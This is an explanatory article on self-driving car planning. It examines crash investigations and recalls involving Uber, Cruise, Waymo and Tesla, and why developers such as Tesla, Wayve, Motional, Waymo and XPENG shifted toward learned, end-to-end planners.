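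The wording of Regulation 185 doesn't favor any design, but some designs can satisfy it more easily than others. A developer has to explain to an assessor why the tests are sufficient and, after an accident, what went wrong. Even when the planner is learned, readable outputs between the system's parts help with both explanations, much as they help engineers with debugging.

The rules therefore give a practical advantage to modular systems, including those with a learned planner, and a smaller one to hand-written planners. Developers of single-network systems have the most to prove, though that could change. The UN group expects intermediate amendments by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029, and these may include the first requirements written specifically for end-to-end systems.

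## What do crash and recall records say about planning?

American regulators ask to see very little of a planner before launch, but they collect a lot of information once something goes wrong. Investigation and recall files sometimes show why a car drove badly, which crash rates cannot do, so the files can be used to test the argument that engineers can trace and correct a planner's mistakes.

Most of these records come from two federal agencies and the companies they oversee. NHTSA can open a preliminary evaluation of a suspected defect, upgrade it to an engineering analysis, and seek a recall. A company that issues a recall must describe the defect and the remedy, which for driving software is usually an update. If the problem continues, NHTSA can open a recall query into whether the remedy worked. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for the probable cause of individual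 crashes and recommends changes, but it cannot require them.

### Uber's one-second delay

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver behind the wheel struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she walked a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's 2019 report on the crash lists how the software classified her in the last few seconds before impact.

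| Time before impact | Classification | What the software expected or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | Detected her for the first time |
| 5.2 s | Unidentified object | Expected her to stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | Vehicle, then alternating | Expected her to stay still or to continue along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | The same |
| 1.5 s | Unidentified object | Planned to steer around her |
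| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Expected her to move into the car's path, too late to steer around |
| 0.2 s | Bicycle | Began to slow the car and sounded an alert |

Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so its predictions never reflected her steady movement across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

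Uber had deliberately added the delay between 1.2 and 0.2 seconds before impact because false alarms were making its cars brake violently. When the planned response was to brake hard or swerve, the software waited one second to confirm the danger and give the safety driver a chance to act. If full braking could no longer prevent a collision after the wait, the car would only slow gently and sound an alert.

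The car was travelling at about 69 km/h when the wait began and hit her at about 63 km/h. Full braking at 7 m/s² from the start of the wait would have cut the impact speed to about 28 km/h, by a rough calculation that ignores the time brakes take to respond.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road while looking at a phone. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of drivers. The perception, prediction and planning software had all contributed to the crash. Uber removed the one-second wait and made the software keep an object's history when its classification changed. When Uber ran the new version on the recorded sensor data, the software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

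Investigators could reconstruct these steps because the software's parts passed readable outputs to one another, and engineers could then correct particular steps. But the wait was a rule that people had chosen, so a reviewer who read its code would have found it working as its designers intended.

### Cruise's pull-over

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then drove about 6 metres further, at up to about 12 km/h, with the woman underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

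In its recall report that November, Cruise blamed its collision detection software, which had mistaken the crash for a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over out of traffic after a side impact, so the taxi pulled over. That rule is sensible after a scrape with another vehicle, but here the planner applied it to a wrong description of the crash, and the rule didn't require it to check for a person under the car.

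Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay stopped after a similar collision. It estimated that the old version could have led to another such collision, with a risk of serious injury, once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A developer would have to drive 30 million to 300 million miles to have a 95% chance of encountering a fault that rare, according to the formula for test mileage.

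The Uber and Cruise crashes support the case for readable outputs, since both companies could name the step that went wrong. But they also count against writing the decisions by hand, because in each crash a fixed response that engineers had designed for an ordinary situation made an unusual one worse.

### A new forecast and an old feature

Waymo's school bus recall began with a change to prediction. American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out. NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), on 17 October 2025 after media reports that a Waymo car had not stopped for one.

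Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has features that keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. These features had not caused this problem until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new method, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to get out of the way while the bus's lights were still flashing.

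Neither part had to be faulty by itself. Getting out of a bus's way is usually right, and the new forecasts may have been better on average than the old ones. Checking each part separately, as Bagnell recommends, could therefore have missed the fault. An engineer reviewing a change to the forecasts would have had little reason to think about stop arms.

Waymo did find the cause quickly:

- On 22 September, a car slowed to 8 km/h for a school bus and then drove past it. Waymo later identified this as the first known case.
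- In October, engineers looking into a rise in such events found the cause and wrote a correction.
- On 30 October, a safety committee decided to release the correction without waiting for the next regular update.
- Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed it on all the affected vehicles.

The whole process took eight weeks. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault but no collisions. The corrected software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for the bus.

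The filing doesn't show whether the new prediction method was a neural network, though Waymo's published research on forecasting relies on them. It also doesn't show whether engineers wrote the priority-vehicle features by hand. Nothing in the filing suggests that a learned planner had copied human drivers, who also pass stopped school buses, and Waymo gave a different cause. Waymo's Safety Board did look at how often human drivers pass stopped school buses before it decided on a recall.

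### Did the school bus fix work?

By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing its stopped school buses since the start of the school year. In one case, according to The Robot Report, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district complained that five of the 19 happened after Waymo assured it that software updates would solve the problem.

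On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it would stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested, and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo announced a recall on 5 December, but told Axios that its fixes were sufficient and it would not suspend service (*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

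Some of the five later cases may have involved cars that didn't have the update yet. CBT News' *waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in texas* includes the district's report of another case on 1 December. A missing update can't explain that case, because Waymo had finished installing the update two weeks earlier.

A case from January 2026 had a different cause. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on a wide street in Austin. Its software then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

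Even if the November correction had worked perfectly, this car would still have gone, because a person overruled its correct decision to stop. But the software also allowed that person to make the car go illegally, when it could have stayed stopped until the bus moved. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA found most of the school bus incidents had happened after Waymo finished the fix, and that the agency wants to know whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Koopman had already concluded in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had not fully solved the problem.

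That conclusion is fair, but the fix may still have made incidents less frequent, even if most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished correcting it, whereas schools were open for roughly 35 weeks between then and the query. If there had been 20 incidents in the first period and 25 in the second, to use invented numbers, the weekly rate would have fallen by about two-thirds.

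Outsiders can't do this calculation with the real numbers because NHTSA marked the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March, which would suggest that later changes helped, but passing a school bus doesn't lead to a citation if nobody films or reports it.

### Water that the car had detected

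The recall that points most clearly to a bad decision concerns flooded roads. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 64 km/h (40 mph). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo explains that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and carried on. The water was too deep. The perception system had detected the hazard, but the planner didn't respond strongly enough.

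The recall covers 3,791 vehicles and software dating back to March 2022, and Waymo did not blame a particular update, so the weakness may have existed for years before a flood exposed it. The gap could have arisen because engineers never set a maximum water depth for fast roads in a hand-coded planner, or because a learned planner's training data contained few floods, and the filing doesn't support one explanation over the other.

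Waymo first restricted where and when its cars could drive if there was a higher risk of meeting a flooded high-speed road, and changed their maps. It applied these limits on the day of the incident, but had no final remedy when it filed the recall in May. NHTSA (2026) told Waymo that it would have to describe one in an amended report. Waymo knew which decision was wrong but had no ready correction. Stopping for any standing water would leave taxis stranded at puddles, and a better rule needs an estimate of depth that sensors may not be able to provide.

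### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened its freeway rides to the public in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two groups of incidents in which its cars entered construction zones. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction on 18 May.

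Waymo attributes the Phoenix cases to a failure to recognise the signs, which is a perception fault. For the Bay Area cases, it says the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, did not recognise the construction zone, or both. The first cause would be a planning fault, similar to the parked van example, in which a planner that gave more weight to one penalty accepted more risk of another kind. But Waymo doesn't describe how its software sets such priorities, and a learned planner can get them wrong as easily as a formula can.

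Waymo's remedy addressed both causes. The company stopped driverless freeway trips, then updated the software on all its driverless cars between 16 and 29 June. The update made the cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed a car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help. Freeway trips began to resume on 25 June, before every car had the update.

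Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, so the fix had not ended the problem. The first recall had listed 13 incidents, but nobody has published the freeway mileage that would show whether they had become rarer.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, effective 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes the two events behind the order. Three cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280 in San Francisco while they were deliberately slowing traffic behind them. Rivers adds that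 the car briefly drove onto the shoulder to do so.

Waymo must prove that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before it can return to California's freeways. It also paused freeway trips in the rest of the country. Hogan notes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the pauses put the whole fleet back on local roads and minor highways.

On 19 November, Waymo filed a second recall for closed freeway lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo was still working on the remedy. Waymo is keeping the cars away for now, as with the floods.

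Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of the autumn incidents, so they don't appear in its comparison of crash rates with human drivers and don't contradict it. A car that drives at speed past road workers and misses them adds only crash-free miles to the statistics. Recall records can show this kind of danger before anyone gets hurt.

### When an officer disappears from view

Waymo filed another recall the same day, covering how its cars behave at junctions where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic. In the incident that led to it, a Waymo car followed an officer's directions, something briefly hid the officer, and a collision followed. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed.

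If the car stopped correctly and then moved off when it lost sight of the officer, its software wrongly treated the officer's instruction as over once the officer was out of view. Uber's software had also discarded useful history, though for a different reason. It is unclear from public accounts whether Waymo's perception software dropped the officer from the scene or the planner still had the information and did not use it.

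Waymo's recalls therefore support only part of the case for components that engineers can inspect. The company could often name a cause within weeks, and in the school bus case it could point to one change in one release. But it also named and corrected a cause for the construction-zone incidents, and had to file again within five months. A named cause can be accurate for the cases engineers have studied and still cover only some of the ways a car can make the same mistake. "The car did not recognise the construction zone" could apply to many scenes, with different signs, cones, lighting and traffic, so engineers have to keep testing this ability after they fix a particular failure.

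### Tesla's red lights and wrong lanes

Federal investigators have investigated Tesla's FSD mostly as a driver-assistance system. On 7 October 2025 they opened a preliminary evaluation of traffic violations (NHTSA, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025). The evaluation covered about 2.9 million vehicles and began with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths.

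| Reported behaviour | Crash reports filed under NHTSA's rules | Complaints | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going through a red light or not staying stopped at one | 6 | 18 | 1 |
| Entering an opposing lane or turning the wrong way | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn lane, or turning from a lane that goes straight | 4 | 6 | 1 |

Some complaints describe more than one of these.

A car that enters a junction on red may have misread the light, read a light meant for another lane, or read the right light correctly and gone anyway. Only the last is purely a planning mistake. Some drivers complained that the car had not detected or displayed the correct signal, which suggests a perception fault. In other cases, the car stopped completely and then set off while the light was still red, which any of the three mistakes could explain.

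Several cars ran a red light at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, so something about that junction probably caused the software to fail. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since dealt with the problem there, but did not explain how. Tesla may have corrected a map or trained the network on more recordings of the junction. Either change might help in Joppa without improving how the cars handle junctions that look similar.

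By December 2025 the number of complaints had risen to 62, alongside 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Tesla for a timeline of every crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Each timeline was to include what the system perceived, whether that was accurate, whether it conflicted with the map, and what the system planned to do. Bagnell argued that a modular system lets engineers answer similar questions. Good answers would show whether perception or planning had failed, and would also test how much Tesla can find out about its own network.

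The investigators also asked whether an attentive driver could have stepped in, which is central to the case because FSD relies on a person to correct its mistakes. In some reports, the car moved into an opposing lane too suddenly for the driver to have much chance to react.

The number of reports is not a count of mistakes by a learned planner. A preliminary evaluation does not establish that a defect exists, and this one covers every version of FSD, including those from before Tesla replaced its "explicit, modular approach" in about 2023.

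### Cameras in glare and dust

The other large federal investigation of FSD is further along and has even less to do with planning. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. By then, the agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026).

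Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and now relies on cameras alone. It added software that was supposed to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software either failed to detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's own files contained further crashes of this kind, and in each one FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

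Neither a learned planner nor a hand-coded one can brake for a vehicle that hasn't been detected. Better planning could have helped only if the software had detected how limited its view was and slowed the car. The choice of sensors is therefore a more likely explanation for these crashes than the choice of planner. The fatal crash also happened in November 2023, around the time Tesla was changing its approach, and NHTSA doesn't state which kind of planner the car was using.

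Tesla began work on a better detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported that crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the improvement might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes, so it would have left the other six unaffected even though the faulty part was known.

### What "engaged" leaves open

Knowing that self-driving software was on during a crash isn't enough to tell whether it caused the crash. In Texas in 2026, a Tesla left the road and killed a woman in her home. Federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, according to the Associated Press's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026), so the software was apparently not the cause.

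A Tesla crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and killed a man. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, reports that Tesla's data confirm its driver assistance was engaged, but that the company redacted the rest of the data. As a result, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can tell whether the software or the driver steered the car across the median, or whether something else happened first.

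Tesla's driverless cars have a much shorter record. In September 2026 NHTSA received a petition alleging that they exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four reports and no crashes for an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The agency is reviewing the petition to decide whether to investigate. If the allegation is true, a car might have missed the sign, failed to recognize that the zone was active, or learned to speed from human drivers who do so there.

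### Why the records cannot rank the designs

Waymo's recalls and the investigations of Tesla measure different things, so comparing them can't show whether modular or single-network driving works better.

Human supervision keeps some of a system's mistakes out of the crash records, because drivers correct them before they cause an incident. If one system makes 1,000 dangerous mistakes and supervising drivers correct 99% of them, 10 lead to an incident. A driverless system that makes 20 such mistakes, with nobody to correct them, could have 20 incidents, and so twice as many entries in the records even though its software is safer.

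The chance that somebody notices an incident also varies. School buses in Austin carry cameras that film every vehicle passing their stop arms. Waymo owns and monitors its cars, so it could find the first school bus case before anybody issued a citation. Many of the FSD reports came from owners who complained. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting.

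NHTSA also requires companies to report more minor crashes for driverless cars than for cars with driver assistance. Reports can also leave out the most important fact, as when Cruise's first reports to NHTSA did not mention that its taxi had dragged the woman. The agency later fined the company.

The cars differ in more than their planners. Waymo uses lidar, radar and cameras on roads that it has mapped, while Tesla uses cameras almost anywhere its customers drive. Waymo's closed-lane incidents came after it opened freeway rides to the public, so a company that had stayed on city streets would have had none. Recalls also depend partly on a company's willingness to issue them. Waymo recalled software over incidents in which nobody got hurt, and a more reluctant company with the same faults would have fewer recalls.

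Redactions remove much of the information that readers could use to correct for these differences, such as which software version was running and what it had perceived and planned. NHTSA may hold some of this information, but it has kept Waymo's school bus total confidential, and its rules let Tesla request confidentiality for its answers.

Even complete files would not allow a clean comparison of learned and hand-coded planners. In 2024, before any of these recalls, Waymo described a learned model that helped generate its driving plans. The cars in its school bus, flood and freeway incidents therefore probably combined learned planning with other software, and Waymo has not said which made the final decision in any of the incidents.

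## Why did developers turn to learned planners?

By 2026 several large developers had moved at least part of their planning from hand-written code to neural networks. Crash records contain little information about this change, so nearly everything known about it comes from the developers, who had a financial interest in presenting it favorably because they were selling cars, software or shares.

### Tesla's 300,000 lines of code

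Tesla made the most abrupt change. In August 2023, Elon Musk livestreamed a drive through Palo Alto in a car running a test build of FSD version 12. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) quotes Musk as saying that version 11 had over 300,000 lines of C++ code and version 12 had "basically none of that".

The often repeated figure of 300,000 lines of code seems to start there. In September 2023, Musk told a conference that "about 300,000 lines" controlled the car (Teslarati, 2023). Tesla then put the number in the release notes for version 12, which customers began to receive in January 2024. The notes describe a single network, trained on millions of video clips, "replacing over 300k lines of explicit C++ code" (Electrek, *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*, 2024).

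Every version of the figure therefore comes from Tesla, and no outsider appears to have counted the lines. The release notes also refer only to driving on city streets. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla moved highway driving to the network only at the end of September 2024. A learned planner was probably not driving in the fatal November 2023 crash in poor visibility that NHTSA is investigating, because customers still had version 11 then.

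Version 12 learned by imitation. In Tesla North's *Tesla Developed FSD 12 in 8 Months* (2023), the Tesla engineer Dhaval Shroff describes it as "like ChatGPT, but for cars". According to Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, quoted by Greenspun (2023), the project had analysed 10 million frames of video from customers' cars by early 2023. People graded the driving so that Tesla could train the network on what "a five-star Uber driver would do".

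Ashok Elluswamy gave Tesla's main reason in October 2025, in a post that the blogger qwagrox reproduces: "Codifying human values is incredibly difficult. It is easier to learn them from data." In his example, a car must either drive through a large puddle or go around it in the oncoming lane. Entering that lane is normally dangerous, but here enough of the road is visible to show that nothing is coming. A hand-coded planner would need a penalty for the puddle based on its size and one for the oncoming lane based on how much of the road was visible. Engineers could write both, but there would always be another such trade-off. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* adds the case of an animal at the roadside that may or may not mean to cross.

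The argument is sound but incomplete, because Tesla still had to decide which human values to copy. In the 2023 livestream, the car slowed for a stop sign and rolled over the line. Elluswamy said only 0.5% of human drivers stop completely, and Musk said Tesla had trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. Tesla's staff were still enforcing the rule, but through their choice of training examples instead of code. During the same drive, Musk had to take over when the car nearly ran a red light.

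### Wayve's bet on one network

Wayve has aimed to build a single learned system that drives the car since Alex Kendall co-founded the company in 2017. Fortune (2025) reports that Musk was not convinced by the idea at first. In venture capital firm Sequoia Capital's podcast *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Kendall recalls hundreds of meetings in which people said such a system was unsafe or impossible to understand.

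Kendall accepts that the second objection was probably reasonable five or ten years earlier, but says engineers now have good tools for studying networks, and calls it naive to expect to trace a complex machine's decision to a single line of code. Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, is less sure. In Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), Akashi calls Wayve's system the "most advanced" but finds it "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions". Nissan plans to sell cars with this software, so Akashi had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

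Much of Wayve's method depends on world models, which are networks that predict how a scene will change. The first one Wayve used on the road, in 2018, had only 100,000 adjustable numbers and produced an image of 30 by 3 pixels. It served as a small simulator in which the driving network could learn by trial and error. Its successor, GAIA, generates realistic views from several cameras at once. Kendall says that cars trained this way edge forward at a blind turn until they can see, a behaviour that Autoware's engineers wrote by hand.

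Wayve also had a commercial reason to want one network. It sells software to carmakers whose vehicles have different sensors, and building a separate system for each would cost too much. Kendall's best evidence that the network adapts is from Tokyo, where journalists rode in a Nissan with Wayve's software four months after the company first drove in the city. *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Mercedes-Benz signed a deal in September 2026 to put the software in production cars within two years.

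Adapting quickly to a city does not show that a system can drive there safely without a person. Wayve (2026) announced its first supervised public rides in London, with Uber, on 3 September. Britain opened a legal route to driverless taxis in May, but the service did not use it. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the cars have private hire licences, so the law requires a human on board. For now, Wayve's record with passengers, like that of Tesla's FSD, measures how safely the network and a human drive together.

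### Motional and the trouble with more rules

*Transitioning from Rule-Based to ML-Powered Motion Planning* (Hu, 2025), from the self-driving developer Motional, explains why a company would give up a hand-coded planner. It says that rules "conflict and interact in unforeseen ways", so debugging gets harder as the system grows. This weakens one of the main arguments for hand-written code, that engineers can trace a bad decision and correct it.

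Like NVIDIA's engineers, Hu objects that the planner receives only the information that engineers selected. Hu adds that small errors in perception grow as they pass through prediction into planning.

Motional's new planner works in three steps:

1. A prediction network turns the road users and the map into a learned description of the scene.
2. The network proposes a small set of trajectories, and conventional optimisation code adds more.
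3. A second network ranks them all for safety, comfort and resemblance to human driving.

Boss's planner had a similar structure, but Motional trained the parts that engineers used to write, so learning now predicts, proposes and scores.

To deal with compounding errors, the company also trained the planner over several simulated steps at a time, so that the network's mistakes affected the situations it faced next and it learned to correct them. This method, called closed-loop training, needed more than ten times as much computing as ordinary training, until Motional built software that reduced the requirement by a factor of more than eight. The amount of computing needed helps explain why closed-loop training was not an obvious choice earlier. Hu describes the planner as a first step and gives no results that compare it with the old one.

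### EMMA, a language model that plans

In *EMMA*, Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024) at Waymo tried something close to single-network driving. They started with Gemini, Google's large language model, which can interpret images as well as text. They gave it video from the car's cameras, an instruction such as "turn left" and the car's recent positions, and it produced a trajectory written as text. An output that begins "0.83, 0.01" puts the car 83 centimetres ahead and 1 centimetre to the side a fifth of a second later.

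The researchers hoped that training a model on much of the internet would give it information that driving recordings rarely include. Their results on nuScenes partly support this idea. The table gives the average distance, over three seconds, between the planned positions and the human driver's.

| Network | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Small network with no camera images | 0.35 m |
| EMMA, trained from scratch | 0.37 m |
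| EMMA, starting from Gemini | 0.32 m |
| EMMA, also trained on Waymo's own recordings | 0.29 m |

Gemini's general knowledge and more driving data both helped. But the best version came only 6 centimetres closer to the human driver's path than a network that could not see the road, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in the benchmark.

EMMA's result on Waymo's own benchmark is more convincing because the test is harder. After five seconds, EMMA's planned position was 0.54 metres from the human driver's, 13.5% less than the best earlier model's 0.63 metres. The earlier model had the advantage of a map and a lidar-based list of objects, while EMMA had only cameras. EMMA also planned 6.7% better when it first wrote down the important objects, what they were doing and a general decision such as "keep speed, then brake". Having it describe the weather and the road made no difference.

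All of these are open-loop results, so they don't show how well EMMA would drive. Hwang and colleagues also name several obstacles to using it in a car:

- It takes in at most four video frames, so it has almost no memory of what happened earlier.
- It cannot use lidar or radar.
- It can list objects and give reasons, but these may not match the trajectory that it chooses, which makes its decisions hard to verify.
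- Closed-loop tests would need realistic simulated camera images, which take a lot of computing.
- It is slow. A version tuned for speed produced three plans a second.

At that rate, a car moving at 50 km/h travels about 4.6 metres between plans. The faster version also skipped the written reasoning that had improved EMMA's planning.

### The Waymo Foundation Model, part by part

In December 2025 Waymo described the system in its driverless cars, which uses some of EMMA's ideas and avoids several of its limits. The company calls it the Waymo Foundation Model. It has three main parts:

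1. The sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It is built for quick reactions, and outputs a list of objects along with embeddings, which are strings of numbers that carry learned information about the scene.
2. The driving vision-language model, trained using Gemini, interprets camera images more slowly. Waymo's example is a burning vehicle ahead. The lane beside it may be physically clear, but this part can signal that the car should turn around or take another route.
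3. The world decoder receives the output of both. It predicts what other road users will do, produces a detailed map and generates trajectories for the car.

Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Understanding AI that the system needs a fast part because "milliseconds really matter" when, for example, an object appears from behind a parked car. In August 2026, Waymo added that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and judge positions in space poorly. The slower part therefore gives the decoder hints, and the car can brake before that part finishes reasoning.

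Waymo trains all three parts end to end, so the encoder can learn which details the decoder needs. Because the decoder receives the embeddings as well as the list of objects, it can use details that nobody thought to list. This answers the objection from NVIDIA's and Motional's engineers, and Waymo's engineers can still check the list.

The full models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains a large "teacher" model and then a smaller "student" to reproduce its output, a method called distillation. The student drives the car, and a separate validation layer on board checks each trajectory. Waymo also trains students to run the simulator and to assess the driving, using teachers adapted to those tasks.

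Waymo describes this as the result of a long move towards fewer, larger models. It says the industry's early collections of specialised models turned into "modular spaghetti" that nobody could maintain at scale. The company has not disclosed when the decoder took over from older planning code, or how much of that code remains. Claims Journal reports that Waymo told Reuters in 2026 that it still needs rules and maps to ensure safety.

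### XPENG removes the language step

Monika reports in *XPENG to begin full-scale second-gen VLA push in late March* that end-to-end designs became the dominant approach to driver assistance in China in the year before March 2026. The carmaker XPENG is one of the developers furthest along. Its VLA (vision-language-action) 2.0 system began reaching customers that month.

Earlier vision-language-action (VLA) systems turned what the cameras saw into language, reasoned about it and then chose an action. Reasoning in words takes time, so XPENG removed the language step and says that VLA 2.0 goes directly from vision to action. Waymo dealt with the same problem by keeping the language model as a slower adviser.

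XPENG reports that the new system improved "driving efficiency" by 23%, which measures how well the car gets through traffic but not how often it makes a dangerous mistake. Volkswagen will nevertheless use the system, according to CleanTechnica (2026). XPENG also plans to let it drive without a human driver. S&P Global's *Xpeng unveils mass-produced Level 4 robo-taxi built on GX platform in Guangzhou* describes a taxi that relies on cameras and VLA 2.0, with pilot operations due in 2026 and a fully autonomous service by 2027.

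### Which reasons mattered most

The best-supported reason is that rules are hard to maintain. Motional was describing a planner that its own engineers had written, and Baidu had reported similar trouble in 2018, long before such complaints became common. Waymo's remark about "modular spaghetti" is weaker evidence because its examples are perception models. The remark supports having fewer models, but doesn't by itself favour a learned planner.

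Better learning methods were necessary, but published results can't explain Tesla's timing. Tesla developed version 12 in 2023, the same year simple rules beat every learned planner on the nuPlan benchmark. But Tesla had far more data than the researchers who built those planners, and it was selling driver assistance. Electrek had heard from Tesla's internal test fleet that version 12 was smoother in some situations and "dumber" in others. A company can release such a planner at Level 2, where a human driver supervises, but not in a car without a driver. Waymo needed a more reliable planner for its driverless cars, and its scaling-law experiments gave it reason to expect that performance would keep improving as models grew.

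Entering new cities mattered most to Wayve, whose business depends on it. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Reuters that end-to-end systems should be faster to develop and deploy than traditional ones, but he also said, "I wouldn't say that one technology is safer than the other." Unlike most people quoted on this subject, Khastgir was not speaking for a developer. Waymo's growth suggests that a developer can expand without giving up detailed maps, since it now offers paid rides in about a dozen cities and still maps each one.

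Competition and investors probably affected the timing and the publicity more than the engineering. Tesla was under pressure to show progress. Fortune (2022) reported that the share of American buyers who paid for its $12,000 self-driving option had fallen from 50% at the end of 2019 to 14%. Fortune (2024) reported that Musk had earmarked $10 billion for AI training and computing that year. That expense is easier to justify if more computing leads to better driving.

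Investors' enthusiasm can't explain why Wayve, which has raised $2.8 billion, chose a learned planner in 2017, when few people in the industry took the idea seriously. Kendall credits the success of large language models with changing the industry's mind. That success showed that one large network could learn a wide range of tasks, but not that it could drive safely, and investors who had just seen ChatGPT may not have distinguished between the two.

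### Have the designs converged?

Understanding AI argued in December 2025 that Waymo, Tesla and Wayve are all moving towards end-to-end training with transformers, the type of network behind large language models. Waymo told Axios in August 2026 that "pure end-to-end systems" had missed its safety bar, but this is compatible with Understanding AI's claim because it concerns the design of the finished system rather than its training.

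| | Waymo | Wayve | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains the whole system together | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Depends on the carmaker | Cameras |
| Maps | Detailed maps of each area | No detailed maps needed | Navigation maps |
| Safety software described | Separate layer that checks every trajectory | "Safety expert" part, with few details | None in these accounts |

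Developers now train their systems in similar ways, but the systems still differ in other respects. Understanding AI considers these differences overrated, noting that Waymo's system would look much like its rivals' if the company removed the sensor fusion encoder. But the encoder supplies the list of objects that engineers use to test the system, so without it Waymo would lose much of its evidence that the car is safe.

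The article has better grounds for suspecting that Tesla and Wayve understate how many separate parts their systems have. Kendall says that combining rules with a learned system can produce "the worst of both worlds". But Wayve's approach is less pure than its slogans suggest. Kendall also says that Wayve can't simply add data and hope that a network's false perceptions disappear, and Reuters reports that Wayve's software produces a "safety map" from which it identifies safe paths.

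Waymo's statement deserves some doubt too. The company has not published the tests behind it or said what it counts as safe enough. EMMA's limits make the claim plausible, since a planner that is slow, doesn't use lidar and may produce explanations that don't match its decisions would be hard to put in a driverless taxi. But EMMA was a 2024 research model built on one of the smallest versions of Gemini, and Waymo's failure to make such a system safe enough doesn't prove that nobody else can.

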